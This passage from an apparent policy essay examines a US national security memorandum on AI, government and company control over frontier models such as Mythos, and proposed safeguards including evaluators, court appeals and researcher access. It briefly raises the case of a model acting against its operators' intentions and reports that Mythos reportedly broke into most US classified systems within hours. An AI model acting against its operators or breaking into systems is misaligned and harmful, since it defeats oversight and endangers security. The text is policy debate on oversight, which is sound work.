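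The memorandum also weakens a check that developers normally have on their customers. Agencies must ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or materially change a model the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A commander needs to know that a supplier won't disable a system in the middle of a battle. But structured access relies on the developer's ability to cut off a user who abuses the model, and the approval requirement removes that ability when the user is the state. It could also delay a repair if the developer discovered that the model was acting against its operators' intentions.

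The memorandum forbids agencies to use AI to censor free speech or conduct unlawful surveillance, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum merely pays lip service to civil liberties. The text partly supports this criticism, since it gives nobody a right to enforce its limits in court and puts sensitive matters in a classified annex.

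Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, gives the best defence of the policy in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. Nguyen argues that the government can't build frontier models itself, so it needs ways to rely safely on companies that can. The memorandum requires agencies to test and monitor systems and keep them controllable. Horowitz finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to follow its own rules.

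There is also a practical case for giving security agencies strong models. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the NSA told him that Mythos broke into almost all US classified systems within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*. No agency has publicly confirmed this, but if it is roughly right, the government needed to learn about these weaknesses before an enemy did.

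The White House's limits on Mythos 5 also reached parts of the NSA, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 24 June in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. This looks more like confusion than a plan to hoard the technology, but it is weak reassurance because the memorandum's stated policy is to give agencies such as the NSA more access, and faster.

In the discussion under Tabarrok's essay, a critic asked why anyone should trust companies instead of the government, when companies care only about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok replied that owners care about the future because it affects what their property is worth. A retiring farmer looks after the soil to protect the farm's price, he said, while a politician leaving office has nothing to sell. This argument fails for catastrophes, because a company that kills millions of people can lose no more than its own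 value.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepted that regulation often goes wrong but compared it to surgery on a patient who would otherwise die. He also shared one of the critics' fears, that rules built around tests and safeguards could become a selective pause that spared the large companies that most needed to pause.

### Safeguards, and what they leave standing

Reformers have proposed several ways to limit these dangers. The table matches each safeguard with the danger it reduces most.

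| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria for models and partners | Favouritism towards large firms and allies | Officials can write criteria that only large firms meet |
| Authority from a statute | Improvised powers that officials turn on critics | Congress can grant too much power, or exempt the security agencies |
| Appeal to a court | Retaliation and unexplained refusals | Judges may defer to secret evidence, and many foreign users could not sue |
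| Time limits | Privileged access that never ends | A few weeks can matter before an election, and officials may renew the limit |
| Independent evaluators | False or exaggerated claims of danger | Evaluators don't choose who gets access |
| Guaranteed access for researchers | Loss of outside scrutiny | Ordinary users and most businesses remain shut out |
| Limits on the government's own use | One rule for the public and another for the state | Outsiders can rarely check secret uses |

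The Federation of American Scientists has the most detailed plan for criteria and evaluators. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, would publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the standards used to evaluate models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. These centres would be a good check on companies because they don't depend on developers for money, and their existing secure facilities keep the extra cost down. However, they would be a weaker check on the state because they work for the Defense Department, which wants the models for itself.

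Leicht prefers evaluators outside government. If they became better at testing than the NSA, intelligence agencies could no longer claim that only they understood the danger. But private evaluators may need developers' money, which would give them a reason to be lenient. A government could reduce both problems by using both government and private evaluators and publishing their disagreements.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It wants Congress to define that power, require disclosure, let companies go to court and perhaps keep a right to overrule the president. A time limit would have to cover the whole period in which only partners have the model, but the 30 days in the June order limit only the government's head start on those partners.

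Researchers would need a legal right to access, not just a place on a list that officials control. A law could require developers to let accredited outside teams study any withheld model on secure computers and publish their findings after a short delay for fixing flaws. Teams would also need a way to appeal accreditation decisions, because officials could otherwise use them to exclude critics.

Limits on the state's use of AI are the hardest to enforce. Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful surveillance and the rules on autonomous weapons into law. The earlier proposal to require congressional approval for high-risk uses would go further. Leicht would protect whistleblowers, keep civilian agencies involved and create an investigator of AI incidents with the power to demand evidence but not to regulate. Kokotajlo suggested making developers tell the public what their internal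 systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. All these measures depend on someone inside a secretive organisation telling the truth, so protecting whistleblowers is especially valuable.

Leicht wants Congress to pass a law soon, even if waiting would produce a better-drafted one. He points to the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed hurriedly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which gave the executive more power instead of restraining it. A law written after an AI disaster could easily do the same.

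Domestic safeguards protect people abroad the least. Publishing the framework would at least settle whether developers may share models with allied governments, which Conner lists as an open question. The US government could also promise allies advance notice of a restriction and continued access for their hospitals, power companies and safety institutes. Kokotajlo's most ambitious proposal was a single United Nations project in which many countries could watch the work and vote on each major training run. This would address the complaint that one state has AI capabilities that others lack, but the leading state would have to give up its lead.
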